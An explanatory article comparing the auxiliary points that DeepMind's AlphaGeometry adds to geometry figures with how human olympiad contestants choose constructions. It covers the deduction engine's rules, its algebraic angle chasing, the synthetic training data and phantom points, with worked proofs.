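# AlphaGeometry's auxiliary constructions compared with human olympiad geometry practice

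## What an auxiliary point is and how AlphaGeometry adds one

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in plane Euclidean geometry, the school geometry of points, lines and circles. DeepMind tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Solving a hard IMO geometry problem often requires adding something to the figure that the problem does not mention, such as the midpoint of a segment or an extra circle. In AlphaGeometry, a neural network proposes extra points, and a separate program tries to complete the proof with them by applying fixed rules of geometry.

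AlphaGeometry has two versions. AlphaGeometry 1 appeared in Nature in January 2024. AlphaGeometry2 was part of a system that reached the silver-medal standard at IMO 2024, and its journal paper followed in 2025. AlphaGeometry without a number refers to both.

### The contest and its proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025) allow each country up to six contestants, who sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Contestants may use pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or protractors. The problems are supposed to be new. Participating countries submit proposals with solutions, a committee in the host country narrows them to a confidential shortlist, and a jury of national team leaders picks the final six. Typically two of the six are geometry problems, according to *AlphaGeometry*, Google DeepMind's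 announcement of the first version.

Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Team leaders and official markers assess it separately, using a marking scheme the jury has approved, and then agree on a score. Normally no more than half of the contestants receive a medal, and gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve receives gold. The jury can also give a special prize, separate from the points, for a solution it considers outstanding.

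A geometry problem describes a figure in words and asks for a proof of some fact about it, such as that two circles touch or that three points lie on one line. The contestant answers with a chain of statements, each of which follows from the given conditions, earlier statements or a known theorem. Much of a classical proof consists of angle chasing, which means using known equal angles to find others until the solver has the ones the proof needs. Ratio chasing does the same with ratios of lengths. Contestants can also use computational methods, where they express the figure in coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry and calculate. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, point out that many contestants can reliably solve even very hard problems this way. Contestants who chase angles often have to add a point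 to the figure, while those who calculate may never need to.

### A midpoint in an isosceles triangle

If sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, then the base angles, at B and C, are also equal. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a midpoint in this triangle to illustrate their method in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, the Nature paper on AlphaGeometry 1.

A common way to show that two angles are equal is to find them in matching positions in two congruent triangles, that is, triangles of the same shape and size. The figure contains only one triangle. So add the point D, the midpoint of BC, and join it to A. Now there are two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD, and the proof takes two steps:

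1. AB = AC by assumption, BD = DC because D is the midpoint, and AD belongs to both triangles. Triangles whose three sides match are congruent, so ∠ABD = ∠ACD.
2. B, D and C lie on one line, so ∠ABD is the same angle as ∠ABC, and ∠ACD is the same angle as ∠ACB. Hence ∠ABC = ∠ACB.

D is an auxiliary point. An auxiliary construction is a point, line or circle that the solver adds to the figure and that the problem statement does not mention. Adding D is logically safe because every segment has a midpoint, so D puts no new condition on the triangle, and the conclusion does not refer to it. D is useful because the congruence test in step 1 needs two triangles and a third pair of equal sides, and the original figure has neither.

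A person would probably not write down step 2. The schoolbook proof on the web page *Unexpected proof of Base angles of isosceles triangle theorem* uses the same midpoint and goes straight from the congruent triangles to the equal base angles. Small omissions like this are one reason to be careful when comparing the lengths of machine and human proofs.

Other constructions also work. Another schoolbook proof on the same page draws the perpendicular from A to BC. It meets BC at the same point D, but this proof uses a right angle instead of equal halves, and a different congruence test. Two solvers can therefore add the same point but describe it differently and have different reasons for adding it. Euclid's proof in the *Elements*, which appears online in Clark University's *Proposition 5*, extends the equal sides beyond B and C and uses a point on each extension, F and G. Euclid could hardly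 have used the midpoint proof here, since the three-sides test comes later in his order of theorems and depends on this result.

ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) describes a proof that adds nothing to the figure and compares triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. Side AB of the first triangle equals side AC of the second, AC equals AB, and the angle at A is common to both, so the triangles are congruent and angle B equals angle C. Around 1960 this argument became famous as a supposed computer discovery, and many people took it as a sign that machines could be creative.

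So whether a theorem needs an auxiliary point depends on the tools the solver allows, and this applies to AlphaGeometry too. *À propos d'AlphaGeometry*, by Alain Kuzniak and Laurent Vivier, who study mathematics teaching at Université Paris Cité, examines the program's proof of the third problem of IMO 2015. Step 29, as quoted there, goes from two equal sides to two equal base angles in one move. A program that can make that move doesn't need D to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The example illustrates the method well, but it probably doesn't show what the working program would do with this theorem.

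### How the program adds a point

AlphaGeometry has two parts, a deduction engine and a language model. The deduction engine, called DDAR, is a rule-based program that derives every fact it can from a given figure. People wrote its rules, and it adds no points itself. The language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, as a chatbot does, but its text describes geometric figures in a small formal language. The program also takes problems in formal notation rather than English. Chervonyi and colleagues write the isosceles theorem in AlphaGeometry2's notation as a single line of code words and point names, in which the condition AB = AC becomes `a b = a c`. The conditions come before a question mark, and the goal, the equality of the two base angles, comes after it.

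The engine first applies its rules to the given facts, then to the facts it derives, until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. In the isosceles example, an engine without the base-angle rule stops before reaching the goal. The language model then adds a line to the problem statement, "D as the midpoint of BC". This gives the engine two new facts, that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on a line. The engine runs again and proves that the angles are equal. On a harder problem, it may get stuck again, and the language model then adds another point while keeping the first. The loop ends when the engine finds a proof or the number of rounds reaches a fixed limit. In practice, the program explores many different suggestions in parallel.

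The engine makes every deduction in the finished proof, so a useless suggestion from the language model wastes computing time but cannot lead to a proof of a false theorem.

The hard part is choosing the point, because infinitely many points could be added to a figure. Trinh and colleagues note that earlier geometry programs used hand-written templates and rules of thumb. Their language model instead learned from 100 million theorems and proofs that a computer generated from random figures. About 9 million of these proofs contain an auxiliary construction. The training data included no proofs or problems written by people.

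"No human proofs" is strictly true only of AlphaGeometry 1. AlphaGeometry2 uses the same method with a larger synthetic set of about 300 million theorems, but the full system combines several language models. Chervonyi and colleagues report that one of them started as a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, that had already been trained on public mathematics datasets. Those datasets may well include proofs written by people.

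### The headline results

AlphaGeometry 1 solved 25 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, a test set that its makers translated from IMO papers of 2000 to 2022. The average gold medallist scores 25.9 on the same problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, which covers the geometry problems of 2000 to 2024. The average gold medallist scores 40.9 on that set.

The human scores include fractions of a problem because Trinh and colleagues divided contestants' marks by seven, so a mark of 4 counts as 0.57 of a problem. The program gets either 1 or 0. An average of 25.9 out of 30 corresponds to about six points out of seven on each problem. Trinh and colleagues call the comparison approximate and note that contestants work from ordinary language, while the program receives a translation into a specialised language.

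Kuzniak and Vivier are more sceptical. On the 2015 problem they studied, four of the six American contestants got full marks. In the French team, one contestant got full marks, one got a single point and four got nothing. They argue that results like these depend so much on preparation that comparing the program with students makes little sense, though they accept that it performs like the best-prepared ones. The same caution applies to claims about what "humans" do with a geometry problem, because the people in question are mostly teenagers with years of special training.

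### Whether the points are natural

The number of problems AlphaGeometry solves doesn't show whether the points it adds resemble the ones people choose. If they do, the resemblance needs an explanation, because AlphaGeometry 1's language model was trained without examples of people choosing points.

Ngô Bảo Châu, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, told Google DeepMind that geometry problems are a little like chess, with "a rather small number of sensible moves at every step". If he is right, any competent solver will try many of the same points, however it learned to find them.

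But people also shaped the system by writing the engine's rules and drawing up the construction list, the fixed set of operations used to generate the random training figures. These include taking a centroid or an excentre, points that geometers had named long before. The problem setters matter too. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), a blog post about the Nature paper of the same title, cites a problem by the olympiad coach Evan Chen, who used many auxiliary points and lines to build his figure and then left them out of the statement. A solver who adds a good point to such a problem may be restoring one that the setter removed.

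There is also some reason to expect the opposite. Trinh and colleagues observe that most of the synthetic theorems lack the symmetry typical of theorems that people discover. A model trained on asymmetric figures could easily learn to favor asymmetric constructions.

An auxiliary point can be "natural" in three different senses. It is familiar if it is a standard object, such as a midpoint or the centre of a triangle's circumscribed circle. It is motivated if a human solver could have a reason to try it before seeing the proof, whether or not the neural network chose it for a reason. It is readable if its role in the finished proof is easy to follow.

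The midpoint D is natural in all three senses. A midpoint is a familiar idea, having only one triangle is a reason to cut it in half, and the proof is two lines long. Euclid's F and G are less natural. A patient reader can follow what they do, but a beginner given only the triangle might never think of extending its sides.

The mismatch is different in AlphaGeometry's proof of the 2015 problem. The program added three midpoints, which are very familiar constructions, but the proof runs to about 110 steps and doesn't use one of the midpoints until step 103. Kuzniak and Vivier tried to read it independently, and both gave up at step 40. They judge the proof correct but barely accessible to a human reader. Chen, who reviewed a selection of the program's solutions for Google DeepMind, called the output "human-readable". He was comparing it with pages of coordinate algebra, whereas Kuzniak and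 Vivier could compare it with their own solution of about twenty steps.

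## How human solvers choose auxiliary points

In *How to Solve It*, George Pólya (1945) argues that solvers should not add anything to a figure without a reason. He describes an auxiliary element as something we introduce "in the hope that it will further the solution", and gives two main reasons for introducing one. The first is to make use of a related problem that the solver remembers, whose solution would help but which doesn't yet fit. If the remembered result is about triangles and the figure has none, the solver draws lines to make one. The second is to make use of a definition. A circle consists of the points at a fixed distance from a centre, so a solver who wants to use that definition has to put the centre and some radii into the figure.

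Pólya also accepts adding an element simply because it makes the problem fuller or more familiar, even when the solver has hardly any idea how to use it. But he objects to adding elements "wantonly". He also warns teachers and textbook authors that intelligent readers feel cheated when a tricky line appears from nowhere and solves the problem, because they learn nothing about how to find such a line themselves.

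A point can be motivated even if the solver has no complete plan for using it. But a reason found after the proof is finished doesn't count as motivation, since anyone who has read the proof can think up a reason for almost any point in it.

### Completing a known figure

Olympiad contestants learn many configurations, which are small figures with known properties. One of the best known involves the altitudes of a triangle ABC, the lines from each corner perpendicular to the opposite side. The three altitudes meet at a point H, the orthocentre. The reflection of H in BC lies on the circumcircle, the circle through A, B and C.

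In an acute triangle, the altitudes give ∠HBC = 90° − ∠C and ∠HCB = 90° − ∠B, so ∠BHC = ∠B + ∠C = 180° − ∠A. Reflecting H over BC to H′ preserves this angle, so ∠BH′C = 180° − ∠A. Since A and H′ lie on opposite sides of BC and ∠BAC + ∠BH′C = 180°, the points A, B, H′ and C lie on one circle.

Suppose the problem is to prove that the circle through B, H and C is the same size as the circumcircle of ABC. The problem doesn't mention H′, the reflection of H across BC, but a contestant who knows that H′ lies on the circumcircle has a good reason to add it. Triangles BHC and BH′C are mirror images, so the circles around them are the same size, and the circle around BH′C is the circumcircle of ABC. The contestant may instead think of H′ as the point where the altitude from A, extended, meets the circumcircle again, which is the same point because AH is perpendicular to BC.

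Yufei Zhao's training notes for the 2007 IMO, *Lemmas in Euclidean Geometry*, begin with a less familiar configuration involving the symmedian from A, which is the reflection of the median from A across the bisector of angle A. If the tangents to the circumcircle at B and C meet at D, then AD is the symmedian. A contestant who knows this and finds a symmedian in a problem has a reason to add D, which could otherwise look like a strange choice.

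Contestants build up this stock of figures mainly by solving problems. Evan Chen's olympiad training textbook, *Euclidean Geometry in Mathematical Olympiads*, contains about 300 problems. In the blog post *Undergraduate Math 011*, Chen mentions a common complaint that olympiad geometry is just about knowing configurations or theorems. The complaint has some merit when it comes to choosing points, since H′ is an obvious point to try for someone who knows the figure, but a beginner may never think of it.

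### Finding a partner for a midpoint

A midpoint gives the solver one pair of equal lengths. The midpoints of two sides of a triangle are much more useful, because the segment joining them is parallel to the third side and half as long. A solver who has one midpoint therefore often looks for another.

Take a quadrilateral ABCD whose sides AD and BC are equal but not parallel. Let M be the midpoint of AB and N the midpoint of CD. The problem is to prove that the line MN makes equal angles with AD and BC. M and N don't lie on two sides of one triangle, so the midpoint theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But it does apply after the solver adds P, the midpoint of the diagonal AC:

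1. In triangle ABC, M and P are midpoints of two sides, so MP is parallel to BC and half as long.
2. In triangle ACD, P and N are midpoints of two sides, so PN is parallel to AD and half as long.
3. Since AD = BC, it follows that PM = PN. Triangle PMN is isosceles, so its angles at M and N are equal. These are the angles that MN makes with BC and AD.

P is a sensible point to try because it pairs usefully with each of M and N. The midpoint of the other diagonal, BD, would work equally well.

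Reflecting a point in a midpoint is another common move. Suppose M is the midpoint of side BC in a triangle ABC, and the problem is to prove that AM is shorter than half of AB + AC. The solver reflects A in M to get a point D. The diagonals of ABDC cut each other in half, so ABDC is a parallelogram and BD = AC. In triangle ABD, AD is shorter than AB + BD. Since AD = 2AM and BD = AC, 2AM is less than AB + AC.

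### Bringing lengths and angles together

The last proof works because D puts a copy of AC next to AB, so that all the lengths in the problem belong to one triangle. Sometimes the goal suggests how to do this. Let ABC be an equilateral triangle, and let P be a point on the arc BC of its circumcircle that doesn't contain A. The problem is to prove that PA = PB + PC. If this is true, PA can be split into a piece as long as PB and a piece as long as PC. So a solver can add D on PA with PD = PB, and then only has to prove that AD = PC.

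The angles BPA and BCA stand on the same chord, AB, and on the same side of it, so both are 60°. Triangle PBD has two equal sides with an angle of 60° between them, so it is equilateral. In triangles ABD and CBP, BA = BC, BD = BP, and the angles between these sides are equal because each is 60° minus ∠DBC. The triangles are therefore congruent, and AD = PC.

Solvers also add points to relate angles that are too far apart to compare directly. In an example from Palatnik and Sigler (2019), *Focusing attention on auxiliary lines when introduced into geometric problems*, the solver adds the centre O of a circle and the radii OA and OB to relate two angles that stand on the chord AB and have their vertices on the circle. If the vertices are on the same side of the chord, each angle is half the central angle on the same arc, so the two are equal. Adding the radii also follows Pólya's advice to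 go back to the definition of a circle.

Palatnik and Sigler point out that some added lines divide a complicated figure into manageable parts. A simple case is the line from the apex of an isosceles triangle to the midpoint of its base.

### Keeping the symmetry

Pólya's example of an auxiliary construction comes from a construction problem rather than a proof. The solver must construct triangle ABC from the angle α at A, the length h of the altitude from A, and the perimeter p. It is easy to draw a figure that includes α and h, but harder to see how to include p.

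The two sides that meet at A play the same role in the problem, so Pólya rejects attempts that treat them differently. He extends BC beyond B to a point D with BD = AB, and beyond C to a point E with CE = AC. The segment DE then has length AB + BC + AC, the perimeter of the triangle.

The solver joins A to D and E, which makes two isosceles triangles, ABD and ACE. The angles at D and E are half of ∠B and half of ∠C, so ∠DAE = 90° + α/2. The solver can now construct triangle ADE from its known base, height and angle at A. B is then the point on DE equally far from A and D, and C is the point on DE equally far from A and E.

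D and E are well motivated, even though neither is a standard point of a triangle, such as a midpoint or the orthocentre. The symmetry of the problem and the need to fit p into the figure lead almost directly to them.

### Phantom points

Sometimes a solver can see where a point ought to be but has trouble proving that it is there. Suppose the problem is to prove that, in a triangle ABC with AB and AC unequal, the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC on the circumcircle. The obvious start is to call the meeting point X and try to show that X is on the circle. Then XB = XC, angles XAB and XAC are equal, and triangles XAB and XAC share the side AX. But two sides and an angle that isn't between them don't determine a triangle, so the usual congruence tests don't help.

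It is easier to start from the circle and add M, the midpoint of the arc BC that doesn't contain A. The arcs BM and MC are equal, so the chords MB and MC are equal, and M lies on the perpendicular bisector of BC. Equal arcs also give equal angles at A, so M lies on the bisector of angle A. These two different lines can meet at only one point, so X is M and lies on the circle.

To prove that a point X has a certain property, a solver can define a phantom point M by that property and then prove that M coincides with X. This method helps when the wanted property is easier to start from than the given ones. It also slightly complicates counting added points, because M is a second description of a point already in the figure.

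Contestants often first notice a useful property in a good drawing. Chen (2018), in *Some Notes on Constructing Diagrams*, calls the ability to make good guesses from an accurate diagram one of the most important skills in olympiad geometry, and he recommends buying a decent ruler and compass. In a careful drawing, a contestant who has never seen the orthocentre configuration may still notice that the circumcircle crosses the extended altitude as far below BC as the orthocentre H is above it.

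Chen announced these notes, which include advice on phantom points, in *New oly handout* (2018). One reader liked the notes but asked him to remove a point X from a computer-drawn diagram. The problem didn't mention X, and the reader thought showing it gave away the key idea.

### Larger tools, and calculating instead

Some tools used by contestants change or extend the whole figure:

- Inversion fixes a circle with centre O and radius r and moves every other point P to the point P′ on the ray OP with OP × OP′ = r², which turns circles through O into straight lines and can make a crowded figure much simpler.
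- The radical axis of two circles with different centres is the line of points whose power is the same for both circles (the power of a point is its squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius), and the three radical axes of three circles meet at one point if the centres don't lie on a line, so adding a third circle can prove that three lines meet.
- Projective methods rely on properties that survive when a solver projects a figure from a point onto another line or plane, such as which points lie on a line, and so let the solver carry facts from one part of a figure to another.

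A contestant who sees no useful point can calculate instead. The quadrilateral problem above has a very short proof with vectors. The vector from M to N is half the sum of the vectors from A to D and from B to C. Since those two vectors have equal length, their sum bisects the angle between them. This shows that MN makes equal angles with AD and BC without using P.

Calculation is attractive in an exam because the contestant usually knows what to do next, while someone looking for an auxiliary point can spend an hour and have nothing to write down. However, the algebra may become unmanageable, and one slip can spoil several pages of work.

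Training material treats calculation as a normal part of the subject. Kedlaya's (1999) geometry notes, based on the training programme for the American team, have an appendix on trigonometry, vectors, complex numbers and coordinates. Chen's *Auto-Generated EGMO Solutions Treasury* (2025), a collection of solutions to problems in his textbook, has a chapter on computational geometry. Even Zhao's first proof of the symmedian lemma is a trigonometric calculation. Contestants have also written guides to particular methods. In *Barycentric Coordinates in Olympiad Geometry*, Schindler and Chen (2012) describe a point by weights attached to the three corners of a triangle. They open with a warning against relying on a single tool, but recommend the method for a large class of problems.

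### What studies of solvers found

Pólya and the olympiad coaches draw on experience to describe how good solvers work, or ought to work. Psychologists have recorded some of how skilled solvers work directly. For *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, Koedinger and Anderson (1989) asked five skilled people to think aloud while they solved geometry problems. Two were graduate students in mathematics, two were psychology researchers with long experience of geometry, and one was a high-school geometry teacher. Four solved one problem each and the fifth solved eight, which produced 12 recordings.

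In one problem, a line BD meets AC at D. BD is perpendicular to AC and bisects angle ABC, and the solver has to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. The full proof takes seven steps. One solver read the first condition, marked the right angles on both sides of D, read the second condition and announced that he was done. This took 13 seconds, and he hadn't yet looked at what he was supposed to prove. He had recognised two congruent triangles with a shared side, and he knew that all their matching parts would be equal.

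Koedinger and Anderson concluded that skilled solvers organise their knowledge around typical figures. For each figure, the solver knows a group of facts and which of them are enough to prove the rest. This lets the solver plan with whole figures and fill in the formal steps later. For one of the harder problems, Koedinger and Anderson estimated that a systematic search through the formal rules would visit more than a million states, whereas a search through typical figures would visit at most eight.

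They built a computer model on this idea and used it to predict which steps of a proof people would mention while planning and which they would skip. The predictions were right for 80 of 97 steps, which would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). But eight of the 12 recordings came from one person, so the result is probably less general than the p-value makes it look. Koedinger and Anderson presented the model more fully in *Abstract planning and perceptual chunks* (1990), where they argue that it also helps explain why experts remember problems better.

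The model finds typical figures among the lines already in the diagram, and the study didn't examine how people add new ones. But it does suggest that, if experts remember figures as wholes, seeing most of a figure could bring the missing part to mind. Joining the midpoint of an isosceles triangle's base to the top corner makes the figure that the 13-second solver recognised, two congruent triangles with a shared side. Someone who knows that figure well might look at a bare isosceles triangle and notice that the middle line is missing.

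In *Students' reasons for introducing auxiliary lines in proving situations*, Palatnik and Dreyfus studied three cases in which pairs of high-school students worked on proofs that involved comparing the areas of triangles and parallelograms. The students had two main kinds of reason for adding lines. In some cases they recalled a known result or definition and changed the figure to fit it, as part of a procedure they had learned. In others they expected to learn more from the changed figure. A related paper with the same title follows one pair who combined both kinds of reason.

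These are close to the reasons Pólya gave, so his account describes more than how professional mathematicians like to think. But three small case studies can't show how common each reason is, and the students' explanations may have been tidier than the thoughts that led them to draw the lines.

Both kinds of reason probably apply to olympiad contestants too, since neither recalling a result nor hoping for more information depends on the level of the problem. The balance between them is harder to infer. Wang and Su (2017), in *Interactive, Intelligent Tutoring for Auxiliary Constructions in Geometry Proofs*, describe adding lines and points as a particularly difficult part of school geometry, and note that few tutoring programs teach this skill. Contestants know far more configurations than an ordinary pupil, so they have more to recall, and a point that would be a guess for the pupil may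 be routine for them.

In his foreword to Pólya's *How to Solve It*, Ian Stewart reports that IMO coaches unanimously concluded that students learn to solve problems by having a lot of talent and working through many hard problems, not by following Pólya's strategies. Stewart cites no data for this. He thinks such students already knew the strategies without being taught and mainly needed more mathematics to use them on. If he is right, Pólya's reasons for adding auxiliary elements can still describe what contestants do, even though reading about them doesn't teach students to solve olympiad problems.

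The studies of pupils and skilled adults also used problems much easier than those at the IMO. A plan that takes 13 seconds doesn't show what happens when a contestant tries one point after another for an hour. Published solutions don't show this either, because they normally leave out the points that didn't help.

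## The rules and constructions that human geometers supplied

Olympiad contestants bring years of learned theorems and remembered figures to a problem. AlphaGeometry also starts with a good deal of human geometry, before its language model is trained. People chose the theorems that the deduction engine applies, the kinds of fact it can record, and the operations that build the random figures used for training.

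### A database of school theorems

The engine builds on the deductive database method, which Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang published in 2000. They supplied about 75 rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". The computer applies a rule wherever points in the figure satisfy its "if" part.

Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Newclid*, describe a rebuilt version of AlphaGeometry 1's engine and list its rules by name. Three of the inherited rules, in plain words, are:

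- If E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of AC, then EF is parallel to BC.
- If OA = OB, and O, A and B don't lie on one line, then triangle OAB has equal angles at A and B.
- If A, B, P and Q lie on one circle, then the angles APB and AQB are equal.

The rule about OA and OB is the base-angle theorem itself, so the working program doesn't need the Nature paper's midpoint to prove it.

These are theorems that pupils learn at school, at a much higher level than the axioms of geometry. Hilbert's axioms, for example, start with statements as basic as "a line passes through any two points", and even the base-angle theorem takes some work to derive from them. According to the Nature paper *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, programs with higher-level rules can prove more theorems, and more complex ones, than programs that work in formal languages. With such rules,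 however, the people who write the list decide what counts as a single step.

*Towards a geometry deductive database prover* points out that the rules also determine how many statements such a program can prove, and that it may fail to prove a true one. The choice of rules also reflects the software's purpose. In *Building Dynamic Mathematical Models with Geometry Expert*, Gao, who had educational uses in mind, describes a program that lists every property of a figure it can deduce from a fixed set of rules and gives "an elegant proof" of each.

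AlphaGeometry 1's list has 43 numbered rules, fewer than the original, partly because some of the older rules are built into how the program stores facts. For instance, it groups equal quantities together, so it needs no separate rule to get from a = b and b = c to a = c. Sicca and colleagues also found rules in the code that appear on no list. They cover steps that people usually overlook, such as naming a line by any two of its points.

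### Angle chasing as algebra

Many steps in an angle chase only add and subtract angles, and a list of theorems is poorly suited to this. Trinh and colleagues therefore added algebraic reasoning, which treats each equality as a linear equation. Without any auxiliary points, the rules alone solved 7 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, and the rules and algebra together solved 14.

For angles, the variables are the directions of lines. The direction of line AB, written d(AB), is its angle from a fixed horizontal line. The program ignores multiples of 180°, since turning a line through 180° gives the same line. Parallel lines have equal directions, perpendicular lines have directions that differ by 90°, and the angle between two lines is the difference of their directions.

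The quadrilateral problem from the previous section shows how this works. There, AD = BC, M and N are the midpoints of AB and CD, and the added point P is the midpoint of AC. The goal is to prove that MN makes equal angles with AD and BC. The midpoint rule makes MP parallel to BC and PN parallel to AD. Suppose the engine has also found that PM = PN. The base-angle rule gives

d(MP) − d(MN) = d(MN) − d(PN).

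The program writes the coefficients of these three equations as rows of a table and combines the rows to eliminate variables, a procedure called Gaussian elimination:

| Fact | d(MP) | d(PN) | d(MN) | d(BC) | d(AD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. MP is parallel to BC | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2. PN is parallel to AD | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3. Base angles of PMN | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 − row 1 − row 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

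The last row is the goal, d(BC) + d(AD) = 2d(MN), or d(BC) − d(MN) = d(MN) − d(AD). A contestant would do the same by marking equal angles on the drawing.

Ratio chasing works the same way with logarithms, because the logarithm of AB:CD is log AB − log CD. This is how the engine can get PM = PN:

1. Triangles AMP and ABC are similar, so MP:BC = AM:AB.
2. Triangles CPN and CAD are similar, so PN:AD = CN:CD.
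3. M and N are midpoints, so AM:AB = CN:CD.
4. Therefore MP:BC = PN:AD, and since BC = AD, MP = PN.

The calculation never uses the fact that these ratios are one half. AlphaGeometry 1 had a rule that the ratios at two midpoints are equal, but Sicca and colleagues found that it had no rule giving their value, so they added one.

The program must also identify which equations a conclusion needs, so that the proof cites only those. In an example from the Nature paper, the equations are a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e, and the program deduces that b = d. The first two equations are enough, so the proof can leave out the third.

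AlphaGeometry2 relies even more on algebra. Chervonyi and colleagues dropped the rules about parallel and perpendicular lines because the equations already cover them. The engine now spends most of its time finding similar triangles and sets of four points on a circle, which contestants also look for constantly. On 25 IMO problems that the engine can't solve by itself, the new version cut the average running time from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds.

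### The facts the program can record

AlphaGeometry 1 has nine predicates, or kinds of statement about points. Three are for equal segment lengths, equal angles formed by two pairs of lines, and equal ratios of two pairs of segments. Two give the value of an angle in degrees or the value of a ratio. The other four are for parallel lines, perpendicular lines, three points on a line, and four points on a circle.

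The rules and constructions all describe lines and circles in terms of points, which affects any count of auxiliary constructions. A person who joins A to D has added a line to the drawing, but AlphaGeometry can use the line AD as soon as both points exist. To use a new circle, it may need to add the centre or a further point on the circumference.

Some familiar geometry can't be expressed with the nine predicates. Pythagoras' theorem adds the squares of lengths, and taking logarithms doesn't turn a² + b² = c² into a linear equation, so AlphaGeometry 1 can't use the theorem. Sicca and colleagues find it inconceivable that a human competitor at IMO level would be unable to use it, and they added it to their version.

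The predicates also cannot express that a point lies between two others or inside a triangle. When a rule depends on the arrangement of points, the program checks that arrangement on a drawing with numerical coordinates. Contestants often read the arrangement off the drawing too, and Trinh and colleagues describe this kind of geometry software as built on "human-like" assumptions about how a figure is arranged.

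The shortcut can leave a choice unstated. In AlphaGeometry 1's proof of the second problem of IMO 2009, the auxiliary point D is an intersection of two circles. The circles meet at two points, and the program picks one at random. Sicca and colleagues found that two steps of the published proof fail if D is the other point, and that the engine can't solve the problem with that choice. A reader can't tell from the written description of D which point to draw.

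### Points with names

The construction list supplies human geometry in another way. To make a random training figure, the program starts with a few points and repeatedly applies an operation from the list. Simple operations take the midpoint of a segment, reflect a point in a line, or place a point anywhere on a given circle. Others produce the named centres of a triangle in one move:

- The centroid is where the three medians meet, the lines from each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side.
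- The incentre is the centre of the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides.
- An excentre is the centre of a circle outside the triangle that touches one side and the extensions of the other two.

A program without these operations could still find the same points, but random choices would rarely produce the necessary steps. To reach a centroid, for example, it would have to take the midpoints of two sides of one triangle, join each to the opposite vertex, and intersect those two lines. Trinh and colleagues chose uniformly among the operations available at each stage, so an excentre was about as likely to appear as a much simpler point.

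When the program adds an incentre D of triangle ABC, the engine receives two facts: AD bisects the angle at A, and BD bisects the angle at B. An excentre gives the same two equations because the program ignores multiples of 180° in angles, which makes the inner and outer bisectors of an angle indistinguishable. Only the numerical coordinates separate the two points. Geometers named both points, and the construction list keeps both names.

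This helps explain why the random figures produced known results. Trinh and colleagues report that their program rediscovered some fairly complex theorems from the geometry literature. They attribute this to operations such as "taking centroid" and "taking excentre", which by chance produced the starting conditions of well-known theorems. The synthetic data also contained nearly 20 problems from an existing collection of well-known theorems and moderately difficult exercises, but none from IMO-AG-30.

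Their explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require removing the composite operations, generating the figures again and checking which theorems no longer appear. The rules probably matter too, since a theorem can only enter the data if the engine can prove it.

The list also favored some kinds of geometry over others. Trinh and colleagues chose a language simple enough to work well with the engine and sufficient to describe the problems in IMO-AG-30. The random figures in the training data use much the same vocabulary as olympiad problems, although the team didn't copy any olympiad problems into the data.

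### Two names for one point

AlphaGeometry 1 couldn't accept two points with different names and the same coordinates, which ruled out the phantom-point method. AlphaGeometry2 can use the method because Chervonyi and colleagues added a predicate for two points that coincide. For example, if lines a and b meet at X and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle, the language model has to suggest X′, a point where line a meets the circle. If the engine can prove that X′ also lies on b, it concludes that X and X′ coincide. Any fact about one then holds for the other, so X lies on the circle.

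The sixth problem of IMO 2011 asks for a proof that two circles touch, and AlphaGeometry 1 failed to solve it. The official solution defines a new point K, then proves that K coincides with X, a point where the two circles meet. As Sicca and colleagues explain, AlphaGeometry 1 blocked overlapping points and had no rule for concluding that two points were the same. AlphaGeometry2 solved this problem and the other 29 in IMO-AG-30. Chervonyi and colleagues call the handling of such double points crucial for hard problems, but they made many other improvements at the same time, so it can't explain all of the gain.

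People who know olympiad geometry would recognise this trick at once. Programmers added it to the engine, whereas contestants usually learn it from a coach or a book. The language model has to find an X′ for which the trick works.

### Missing tools

Even AlphaGeometry2 lacks inversion, projective geometry and the radical axis, all of which contestants use on hard problems. Chervonyi and colleagues mention these tools when discussing two problems the program failed to solve, Problem 6 of IMO 2018 and Problem 6 of IMO 2023. They argue that such problems can in theory be solved without the tools, but would require more time, longer proofs and more auxiliary constructions.

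The radical axis shows why. Suppose three circles meet in pairs, at A and B, at C and D, and at E and F. If the lines AB and CD meet, a contestant who knows the radical axis theorem can say immediately that EF passes through the same point. A solver with only circles and similar triangles has to do more:

1. Let X be the point where AB and CD meet. A, B, C and D lie on one circle, and similar triangles give XA × XB = XC × XD.
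2. Draw the line XE and let F′ be its second intersection with the circle through A, B, E and F. Then XA × XB = XE × XF′.
3. So XC × XD = XE × XF′, which puts F′ on the circle through C, D and E. That circle also contains F.
4. F and F′ are now both the second meeting point of the same two circles, so they coincide, and EF passes through X.

The longer proof needs the phantom point F′, and perhaps X if the problem doesn't already mention it. A contestant's solution might contain neither. An unfamiliar point in a machine proof can therefore replace a theorem the engine doesn't have.

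It is harder to judge how much the missing tools limit the program. The sixth problem is usually among the hardest in the contest, so the program might have failed on these two anyway. Sicca and colleagues added six higher-level theorems to their engine, including Pappus's theorem and the Simson line theorem. Some proofs got shorter, but the engine solved no new problems from IMO-AG-30. This supports the claim about proof length. However, the experiment didn't test whether the extra theorems would help a language model that also adds points, and the six didn't include inversion or the radical axis theorem.

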